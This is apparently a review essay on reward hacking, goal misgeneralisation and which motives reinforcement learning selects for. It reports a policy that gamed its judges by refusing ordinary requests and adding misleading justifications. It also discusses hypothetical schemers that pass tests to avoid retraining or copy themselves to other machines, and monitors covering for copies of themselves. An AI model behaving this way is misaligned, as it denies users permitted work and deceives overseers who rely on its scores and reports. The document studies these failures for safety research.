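In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution in training can be counterproductive. They used DPO to train three copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model, with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A larger $\beta$ should keep the trained model closer to the reference model. They then trained each copy further on the average score of three small reward models, and measured its true performance by its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

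At each point in this second stage, they compared how much the predicted reward and the accuracy had grown, each relative to its starting value. Their measure of damage adds up the excess wherever the predicted reward had grown more. As $\beta$ increased, this measure rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8, and the average disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

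This is weak evidence, because three results in random order would fall in this order one time in six. The difference in growth was negative for most of the second stage, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than predicted reward had. The damage measure ignores those periods. For the copy with the lowest $\beta$, the difference reached minus three million, probably because accuracy started at zero and the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The second stage also used a penalty that depended on $\beta$, so the copies differed in more than their earlier training.

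Before the second stage began, the three copies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their output was. This casts doubt on the proposed explanation that a high $\beta$ narrows the range of responses and leaves the policy with fewer ways to genuinely improve. The experiment also doesn't test the pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, because the second stage used the ensemble's plain average, with no penalty for disagreement.

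### Fooling a judge that took no part in training

A more capable evaluator might leave fewer errors to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, trained smaller judges on its scores from 0 to 9, and then used those judges to supply the rewards for several small policies.

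Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning came to earn nearly the maximum from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, as Gao and colleagues had also found. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. When policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

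The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't predict this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on a standard scale of agreement with gpt-oss-120b, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the 14-billion-parameter judge produced the policies that gpt-oss-120b ended up scoring badly.

The policy that did best was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The researchers read about 100 of its answers and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge about whether the refusal was right. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the answers high scores.

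The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The small policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, close to the 92.4 per cent of OpenAI's much stronger o3, and 39.1 per cent on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar trick to score 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts.

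The success with gpt-oss-120b only partly shows transfer, because the small judge had learned from that model's scores and written reasoning. The reasoning seems to have mattered most. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained without the reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well, at 85.1, but policies trained against that judge did not get high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Copying the larger model's reasoning may have given the small judge the same weaknesses, so a policy that exploited one could exploit the other.

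GPT-4.1 is a better test, since it had no part in the training and judged different prompts in a different format. Its high scores show that an exploit can carry over to a new judge, but not that this usually happens. Both large judges come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses, and policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark. Still, a developer who relied on GPT-4.1 would have ranked the Llama policy, which was refusing to write, among the best models available for creative writing.

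## Goals that fit the training rewards and fail in new situations

The Llama policy that refused to write went wrong because its judges rewarded refusals. An agent can also go wrong when every training score was correct. Suppose the toy box stands under the window in all 100 scored rooms, and the person gives a 1 whenever the toys end up in the box. The robot might learn to carry toys to the box or to the window. If it learned to carry them to the window, then in a house where the box stands by the door, it would still steer round the furniture but leave the toys under the window, and the person would give that room a 0.

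Carrying toys to the window is a proxy goal, a goal that earned high reward in training but was not the one the designers intended. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations where the intended goal requires different behaviour.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

A robot whose wheels slip on an unfamiliar carpet has lost competence, and one that gets a 1 for pushing clothes under the sofa is exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The robot at the window moves skilfully, unlike the first, and would score badly under the reward that trained it, unlike the second.

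*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two of these failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world where another bot often showed the way. When the researchers turned its camera image upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the other bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles, lost reward at the wrong spheres and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

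Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises $R$. The agent misgeneralises if there is some other reward $R'$ such that

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in the new situations}$$

Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task well. Their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

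Definitions also differ on how badly the agent must perform. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, require its policies to be far from the best possible under the intended reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using the best possible result as a yardstick, because an agent can fall well short of it and still do some good. They compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, breaking a vase is a loss, but piling toys under the window may be harmless.

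Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the difference between a wrong goal and a lost skill into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$, and the second over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules that map what the agent sees to what it does. Each $\eta$ is a prior. If test reward is low and the first sum is larger than the second on average, the agent counts as pursuing a wrong goal.

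They tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the target used to be, the probability of goal-directed behaviour was above 99.9 per cent. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was about 7 per cent. In large environments the sums require too much computation, and it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

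Langosco and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on the subject, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 levels, the agent played well. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

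The agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall, since both had always led to the coin in training. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

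In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training rewards fit both goals.

An agent can also cause the change that exposes its proxy goal. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but when a monster hits an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step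 episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### What correct scores leave open

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies in every training situation. They prove that if a training method can return any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it can return one that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. It doesn't account for real training methods being more likely to produce some of the fitting goals than others.

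They apply the result to the human simulator of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which gives the answers its evaluator would believe. Training may produce a simulator even if the evaluator is always right in training, as long as she would be wrong in some other situation. If she makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator.

### 298 agents and 276 choices

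Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. Their agents saw pictures of 8-by-8 mazes. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1, every other step gave −0.1, and an episode ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal. The goal objects came in 12 combinations of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

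The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which could be any of the eight red or black ones. That gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Later they added 190 agents whose training had included a worthless distractor object, for a total of 298.

Each test maze held two objects. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

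The first 108 agents had never seen two objects together, so their training did not determine how they should choose between them, and their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young used the Bradley-Terry formula to test whether a single score for each object could account for an agent's choices. In this formula, the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores.

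This formula is restrictive because an agent that prefers A to B at odds of three to one, and B to C at two to one, has to prefer A to C at six to one. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were left out, the scores identified the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, averaged over the larger set of agents.

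### What the agents came to prefer

Shape mostly mattered more than colour, but the result depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. In Langosco and colleagues' work, the agent that chose the yellow gem had favoured colour over shape, so the preference for shape isn't general.

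Agents kept goals they had learned early in training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. Agents whose training covered more features also pursued more kinds of object.

Brown and Young found that when two successive goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. An agent that already heads for red things will also reach red crosses, so it has little left to learn from the second stage. The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

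### Simulating training with ten numbers

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training on a much smaller scale. They call the method latent policy gradients. Ten adjustable numbers, $w$, stand in for the 4.8 million in the real network. A list $\phi$ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. A matrix $S$, the same for all agents, converts $w$ into a value for each feature, and an object's value is the sum for its two features:

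$$v = \phi\cdot S w$$

With two objects in the maze, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are proportional to $e^{v_1}$, $e^{v_2}$ and 1.

The next step is to simulate a stage of training on a goal object with features $\phi_g$ and value $v_g$. If no distractor is present, the chance of reaching the goal is $p = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. The simulation changes $w$ in small steps to increase

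$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is highest when $p$ is one half. The constant $\tau$ stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The direction of each step is

$$\nabla J = (1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

and the changes stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The whole stage therefore comes down to one update:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\;S^{\top}\phi_g$$

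The numerator is the gap between the goal's value at the start of the stage and its target. If earlier training has already raised the value, the gap is small and the goal's new features gain little, which explains blocking. The next stage starts from the final $w$ of the previous one, so earlier values persist.

Finally, the researchers choose $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$ to make the predicted choices match the observed ones. That takes 57 numbers for all 298 agents. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the target value is 1.43. Putting their fitted numbers into the update formula gives these feature values:

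| Feature | Before training | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | 0.67 | 1.15 | −0.19 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.71 | 0.28 | 1.63 |

The cross shape ends up with a value of 0.28 if the agent trained on the red diamond first, and 1.63 if it didn't. The diamond barely loses value in the second stage. The two-stage agent therefore values a red diamond at 1.86 and a red cross at 1.43. When it reaches one of them, the model predicts that it will be the diamond 61 per cent of the time, even though the agent's most recent training rewarded only the cross.

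### How well the simulation predicts

Brown and Young measure error by the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices. Treating all three outcomes as equally likely gives an error of 0.368, and their model reduces it to 0.151. Fitting a value for each feature directly to each agent's choices gives 0.125, the lowest error possible for a model that adds up feature values. Using a separate score for each object, without assuming that feature values add up, gives 0.092. For training histories left out of the fitting, the error of their model rises only to 0.153. Excluding near-ties, their model predicts the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, or 79.0 per cent if the comparison ignores episodes that ended at neither object.

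When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning every option equal probability. On the whole data set, the full model's error was 0.151. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, with an error of 0.204, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, with 0.153. Order has a real effect in particular cases, but it explains little of the overall variation, and the model may not capture its effect well.

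All these agents had the same kind of network and training algorithm, and they trained in the same simple mazes for at most two stages. The researchers trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much chance contributed to a single result. They also modelled an object's value as the sum of its features' values. That suits coloured shapes, but it would fail for a goal such as "toys in the box unless the box is wet".

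### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could say that these networks only turn pictures into moves, and that calling the result a goal adds nothing to a list of learned responses. This is partly right, because any behaviour maximises some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for exactly the moves the agent makes. Saying only that an agent has a goal therefore rules out no behaviour.

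Attributing a specific goal to an agent before a test rules out some of the ways it could behave in that test. "Moves right" and "goes to the wall" described the CoinRun agent equally well until the wall became permeable, and then only "moves right" predicted what it did. A list of the agent's responses in ordinary levels does not cover what it does on the far side of the wall. A goal description can also fail altogether, as it did for the wandering paths in the grid.

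Brown and Young's scores show the advantage on a larger scale. The 24 scores fitted to an agent's choices in 207 pairs give a prediction for each of the other 69 pairs, which a record of the choices alone does not. Every episode also takes place in a new maze, so the same preference has to produce a different sequence of moves each time.

The sceptic could offer a better list, with entries such as "approach crosses strongly and red things weakly", that would make the same predictions as the scores. But that list would describe the agent's goals in the sense Shah and colleagues use, which requires nothing about how the network works inside. The experiments don't show that any of these agents compares possible outcomes before it moves, and the disagreement between the CoinRun agent and its critic suggests that a network need not contain a single unified goal. A harder test would be a maze where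 the agent could reach its preferred object only by doing something that training had never rewarded. An agent that planned how to reach the object might do it, but one that only approached attractive features would not.

### Keeping two explanations of the reward

If two goals fit the training rewards, an agent can keep both as candidates until something distinguishes them. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and saved pictures from the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. The algorithm used the old rewards and the new pictures to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

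| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Trains on the candidate a person picked | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent collects the coin only because it lies in the way. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points to that, possibly just by teaching the agent to avoid monsters and lava. For the last row, a person chose between the candidates after seeing one picture for each, which provided a single bit of information. The agent then practised on the new levels using its own estimate of the reward. Armstrong and colleagues didn't train an agent on true rewards in those levels, so it is unclear how close 71.70 per cent is to the best achievable score.

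The method needs no rewards from the new situation, but it needs pictures of it that include cases where the candidates disagree. The tidying robot would have to see a room with the box by the door before it could ask whether the person cares about the box or the window. The correct explanation also has to be among the candidates. Adding candidates makes that more likely, but it also makes disagreements more likely, and Shah and colleagues warn that an agent that waits for all the candidates to agree may be too cautious to be useful.

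Later work developed the cautious side of this idea. Mohammedalamen and Bowling, for example, trained plant-watering agents on the lowest of ten predicted rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 approach in which an agent detects an unfamiliar situation and accepts a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

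### Searching for the levels that matter

The simplest remedy is to include some training cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the share needed depends on the task. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third, 1 per cent was enough.

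They also prove that rare cases may have no effect on what an agent learns. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and one level in 1,000 has the cheese somewhere other than its usual corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, that mouse counts as fully trained.

Their alternative is to judge an agent by its worst level instead of its average. Let $V^\pi(\theta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, and $V^*(\theta)$ the best possible return there. Minimax-regret training looks for

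$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\,\big[V^*(\theta)-V^\pi(\theta)\big]$$

The agent trains on levels chosen by an adversary, which picks those where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible. A mouse that ignored the cheese would soon face many levels with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that an agent within 0.01 of the best solution to this training problem also comes within 0.01 of the best possible return in any later mixture of the same levels, even if some of them were rare at first.

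In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels with high estimated regret. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the method produced an agent with the right goal when 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. The most advanced version also edited stored levels to make new ones, and calculated the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

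Outside such games, researchers can rarely calculate the best possible return in a level exactly, so they usually substitute the best return the agent has achieved there. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, this substitute made the editing method perform worse than ordinary training. Levels with many keys and few chests distinguished the two goals, but the agent rarely did well in them by chance, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

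If none of the original levels distinguishes the goals, the method can succeed only if its edits create levels that do and the rewards in those levels are correct. This is easy for the toy box, because the designer can move the box and the person will score the result correctly. Minimax-regret training could make things worse in the case of the clothes under the sofa. With an effort penalty of 0.6 for proper tidying, a robot that tidies properly earns 0.4, but it could have earned 1 by hiding the clothes. The regret would be 0.6, so the adversary would keep sending the robot to similar rooms until it learned to hide the clothes.

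## Which goals training tends to select

Unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin, a more capable agent may know that it is being trained and understand what produces its reward. Reward itself is then another goal that fits its past scores, and researchers disagree about how often training will produce an agent that pursues reward.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will generally not produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A tidying robot of this kind would prefer an untidy room and a recorded reward of 1 to a tidy room and a recorded reward of 0.

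In REINFORCE, the return only scales an update that makes the preceding actions more or less likely. If a robot reached for a toy because its network detected one nearby, a reward strengthens the link between detecting toys and reaching for them, but the update does not give the robot a concept of reward or a desire for it.

Reward could also strengthen thoughts about reward, but only if the robot was already acting on such thoughts. Turner compares this with a robot that always works in a blue room. If it picked up toys to see a blue wall, training would strengthen that motive too, but nobody expects the robot to have it in the first place.

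Turner also expects that a robot that values tidy rooms and understands its own training would leave a reward button alone, because pressing the button would change what it values.

Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement-learning methods find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent keeps trying every action, which an agent in the real world would not survive. If pressing a button gives reward, an agent that avoids the button never receives the rewards that would teach it to press it.

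Training selects for reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward, which in the robot's 100 scored rooms includes tidiness. So training doesn't have to produce agents that want reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that.

In 2023 Turner limited the essay's claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner also expected generally intelligent agents to care a little about reward, alongside other things.

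### Planners, and agents that have read about training

Paul Christiano replied in the essay's discussion that reward and task completion sometimes differ during training, because evaluators make mistakes. An agent that chooses whatever it expects the evaluator to reward will then outscore one that does the task. Christiano accepted that this does not prove that training will favour the first agent, but he thought the higher score was a strong reason to expect it. His reply seems right about flawed rewards. Turner's point about equal selection holds only for things that always coincide with the reward in the training data.

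Turner answered with the example of an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for eating raspberries. A maze now offers it a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its tastes, it can stay out of the maze, and no update will teach it to like blueberries. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict the update can also predict the reward of 100, and that existing planning programs would go for the blueberry. The two sides are describing different agents, since one that ranks plans by predicted reward enters the maze and one that ranks them by its learned liking for raspberries stays out. Limiting the argument to REINFORCE and PPO doesn't settle which kind training produces, because either method can train a network that learns to plan internally.

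Language models create a bigger problem for the comparison with the blue room. They learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so some of them may already reason about what a grader wants, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner conceded this in 2025 and thought reward optimisation had become more likely, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it spontaneously. On this view, a model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to pass, but this doesn't show that it wants the reward signal.

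In the discussion of Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one commenter doubted that this distinction was a natural one. Another replied that it might help to trace the causal chain from an action to its reward and ask which point in the chain the agent is aiming at.

### A coding agent and the causes of its selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) traces the effects of reward for an agent that writes computer programs. The agent's reward in each training episode is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model. A higher reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the agent's actions, which gives it more influence over what the agent does in deployment. That influence can in turn lead to other things, such as money or power.

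$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests and reward-model score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{later results}$$

In this model, a motive favours actions that the agent believes will lead to a particular result. The word describes only the agent's behaviour, not how its network works. A motive is fit if the actions it favours cause training to increase its influence.

If an agent wants a high number in a log file, and passing tests is its best way to raise that number, training strengthens the motive. But if the agent can edit the file, and the training procedure reads the reward from somewhere else, editing the file earns no reward. Training can therefore favor this motive in a weak agent and select against it in one with more access to the computer.

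Several motives could earn the coding agent everything its evaluator has to give:

| What the agent wants | Why the motive does well in training | What the agent may do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | Reward decides what training strengthens | Whatever it thinks a grader would score highly |
| Influence in deployment | High reward is the way to get it | Whatever keeps it in use |
| Long-run power, or some goal that needs it | It must get through training first | Seek power when it judges that safe |
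| A patchwork of narrower things | Some piece of it covers each training situation | Depends on the pieces |

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term fitness-seekers for agents that want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers want something that their influence would make possible. For example, a schemer that wanted as many paperclips as possible in ten years would pass today's tests because failing them might lead developers to retrain it. It is slightly less fit than an agent that wants only to be selected, because it might give up reward for a better way to get paperclips, such as copying itself to another computer.

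The patchwork of motives might include passing correct tests, pleasing the reward model and hard-coding answers to wrong tests. Some pieces could be habits with no goal behind them. The patchwork is weak on new kinds of task that no piece covers. If the agent can still work out what the grader will reward on those tasks, training will strengthen the general motive that uses this knowledge. But if developers only ever use a few reward functions, one piece for each may be enough.

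The table omits the goal of doing what the developers intended because it fits a flawed reward less well than the listed goals do. Suppose a test marks 7 as correct when the right answer is 8. An agent that does what its developers want writes a correct program and loses the point, while agents with the listed goals make the program return 7. Developers can fix the test, or they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that returning 7 counts as obeying them.

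A lost point may also change the agent's beliefs instead of its motives. The agent could still want to please the developers but conclude that they like hard-coded answers. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that such an agent would act differently from a reward-seeker if the developers later convinced it that they don't like those answers.

### Five hundred updates

A small invented calculation shows how a modest difference in reward can add up. Suppose one programming task in ten has a faulty test worth 1 point. A reward-seeking motive collects the point and the intended motive doesn't, so reward-seeking earns 0.1 more per update on average. It starts at odds of 1 to 100 against the intended motive. After each update, every motive's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its reward. After $n$ updates the odds are

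$$\frac{1}{100}\times e^{0.1\times 0.1\times n}$$

Five hundred updates multiply the odds by $e^5$, or about 148, and bring them to 1.48 to 1. If these are the only two motives, reward-seeking then has 60 per cent of the total weight. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, it reaches equal weight after 461 updates. Starting from 1 to 10,000, it needs 921, so making the starting odds a hundred times lower only doubles the time.

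Suppose we add a patchwork that starts with ten times the weight of reward-seeking and earns exactly the same rewards. After 500 updates, the patchwork has 86 per cent of the weight, reward-seeking 9 per cent and the intended motive 6 per cent. Selection has nearly removed the intended motive, but the ratio of the patchwork to reward-seeking is still ten to one because both earn the same rewards.

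Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference. The rewards correspond to the evidence, and everything else that makes a motive more or less likely corresponds to the prior. A forecast needs both, so the motive with the highest reward is not necessarily the most probable.

### A motive the agent never tries

The formula lets a rare motive grow at the same rate as a common one. In REINFORCE, the agent has to act on a motive before an update can strengthen it. Suppose one adjustable number, $z$, sets the log-odds that the agent acts on the reward-seeking motive in a given episode, and let $p$ be the corresponding probability. With a step size of 0.1 and the same extra reward of 0.1, the average update is

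$$\Delta z = 0.1\times 0.1\times p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 1 per cent, this is about a hundredth of the growth assumed before, so five hundred updates raise the odds of reward-seeking by about 5 per cent instead of multiplying them by 148. Neither version is a forecast, because real networks have no single number for each motive. Still, the same difference in reward can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how often the agent tries the behaviour.

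*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes these as rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine which solution it learns. For language models, that starting point comes mostly from earlier training on human text. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried those exploits. An exploit that is never tried adds no reward in practice, so the odds stay at their starting values.

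The order of events can also matter. An agent might try a clumsy cheat early, lose reward for it, and never try the subtler cheat that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model helps little if training often goes this way, because the causes of selection would then change with every step.

### More kinds of task

Reward-seeking has an advantage that a single task can't show, which is that it may carry over from one task to another. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this with equations for a model that sometimes reasons about its reward and sometimes relies on habits specific to the task. Its expected reward on task $i$ is

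$$p_i\,s_i + (1-p_i)\,l_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that it reasons about reward, $s_i$ is what it earns on average when it does, and $l_i$ is what it earns when it doesn't. Training raises $p_i$ as long as $s_i$ is the larger. Meanwhile both kinds of skill improve with practice, and each gets practice only when the model uses it. If the habits start out more common and improve quickly, they catch up before reward-seeking has spread, and its advantage disappears.

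Suppose 500 updates are split evenly among 50 kinds of task. A habit that works for only one kind is reinforced by at most ten updates, while a way of reasoning about graders that works for every kind could be reinforced by all 500. In the simulations, the less likely the model was to reason about reward at the start, the more kinds of task were needed for such reasoning to become dominant. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

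That result depends on the simulations' assumptions. They assume that reasoning about reward helps at the start and carries over at least as well as habits do. They also assume that learning a task by habit doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. This is unlikely, since a program usually has to work to satisfy a grader, so a model seeking reward still benefits from knowing how to write one that works. Broadly useful skills such as arithmetic also carry over without any reasoning about reward. The essay proposes measuring these quantities in language models trained for the purpose. The idea that more varied training encourages reward-seeking is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

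### Simplicity, speed and the number of goals

Training could favour one motive over another even when both earn the same reward. A single goal that applies everywhere may take up less of the network than a patchwork of narrower ones, which would favour both reward-seekers and schemers. A patchwork may be quicker to use, because the agent can follow a habit without working out what the grader will reward. A reward-seeker can have both advantages if it relies on habits and overrides them when they would reduce its reward.

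A schemer seeks reward as a means to some other goal, which adds a step to its reasoning. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, has to recall that passing tests leads to paperclips before it tries to pass one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, 2026) suggests that the agent could lose this step if training never gives it a reason to do anything except get reward. It would then want reward for its own sake.

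A counting argument favours long-term goals over reward-seeking, because there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, and nearly all of them would lead a capable agent to behave well in training. But the argument also has to account for how likely training is to produce each goal. If there are 1,000 such goals and each is 10,000 times less likely than reward-seeking, together they are still ten times less likely. One commenter on the behavioural selection model made this objection, saying that counting arguments are invalid unless they start from what neural networks tend to learn. Nobody has measured those tendencies for goals of this kind, so arguments from simplicity, speed and counting don't yet give numerical estimates of how likely each goal is.

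### What developers' tests select for

Developers test an agent before releasing it, and if they dislike the results they change the training and try again, which makes testing a second round of selection. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. An agent that wants influence in deployment declines, and so does a schemer that needs to be deployed.

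Suppose a company trains many candidate models and keeps only those that pass three independent tests. Half of the candidates seek reward, and each has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test. Another 5 per cent seek influence and have a 90 per cent chance, while the remaining 45 per cent have the intended motive and a 95 per cent chance.

| Motive | Before testing | After three tests |
|---|---|---|
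| Reward | 50% | 1% |
| Influence in deployment | 5% | 9% |
| Intended | 45% | 90% |

Testing has doubled the share of good models. It has also raised the share of influence-seekers among the bad models from one in eleven to nine in ten. Influence-seekers are the hardest to catch with more tests of the same kind.

The result could be worse if the company trains against its tests instead of discarding the models that fail, because a reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that companies in a race will be tempted to train against their tests, since the alternatives are to deploy a model they know to be misaligned or to fall behind. An honest test also works only if the agent trusts it, and an agent might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves.

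An agent that seeks reward may care about the reward for the whole episode or only about the return from its current action. The two kinds of agent behave alike when an episode has a single reward at the end, but the second may be safer because it is hard to seize control of anything with one action. Caring only about its own reward can also make an agent useful as a monitor. If developers set it to monitor another copy of itself, it gains nothing by covering up for the copy, at least as long as it expects the developers to recognise and reward a correct report.

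### A reward-seeker in an unscored case

An agent that wants reward has no obvious goal when nobody is scoring it. *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes two ways it might behave. It could act on even a small chance that it is still in training, because only then does its choice affect its reward. It would then do what it expects a grader to like, even when nobody is scoring it. Or it could give reward less weight as scoring becomes less likely, and act more on its other motives.

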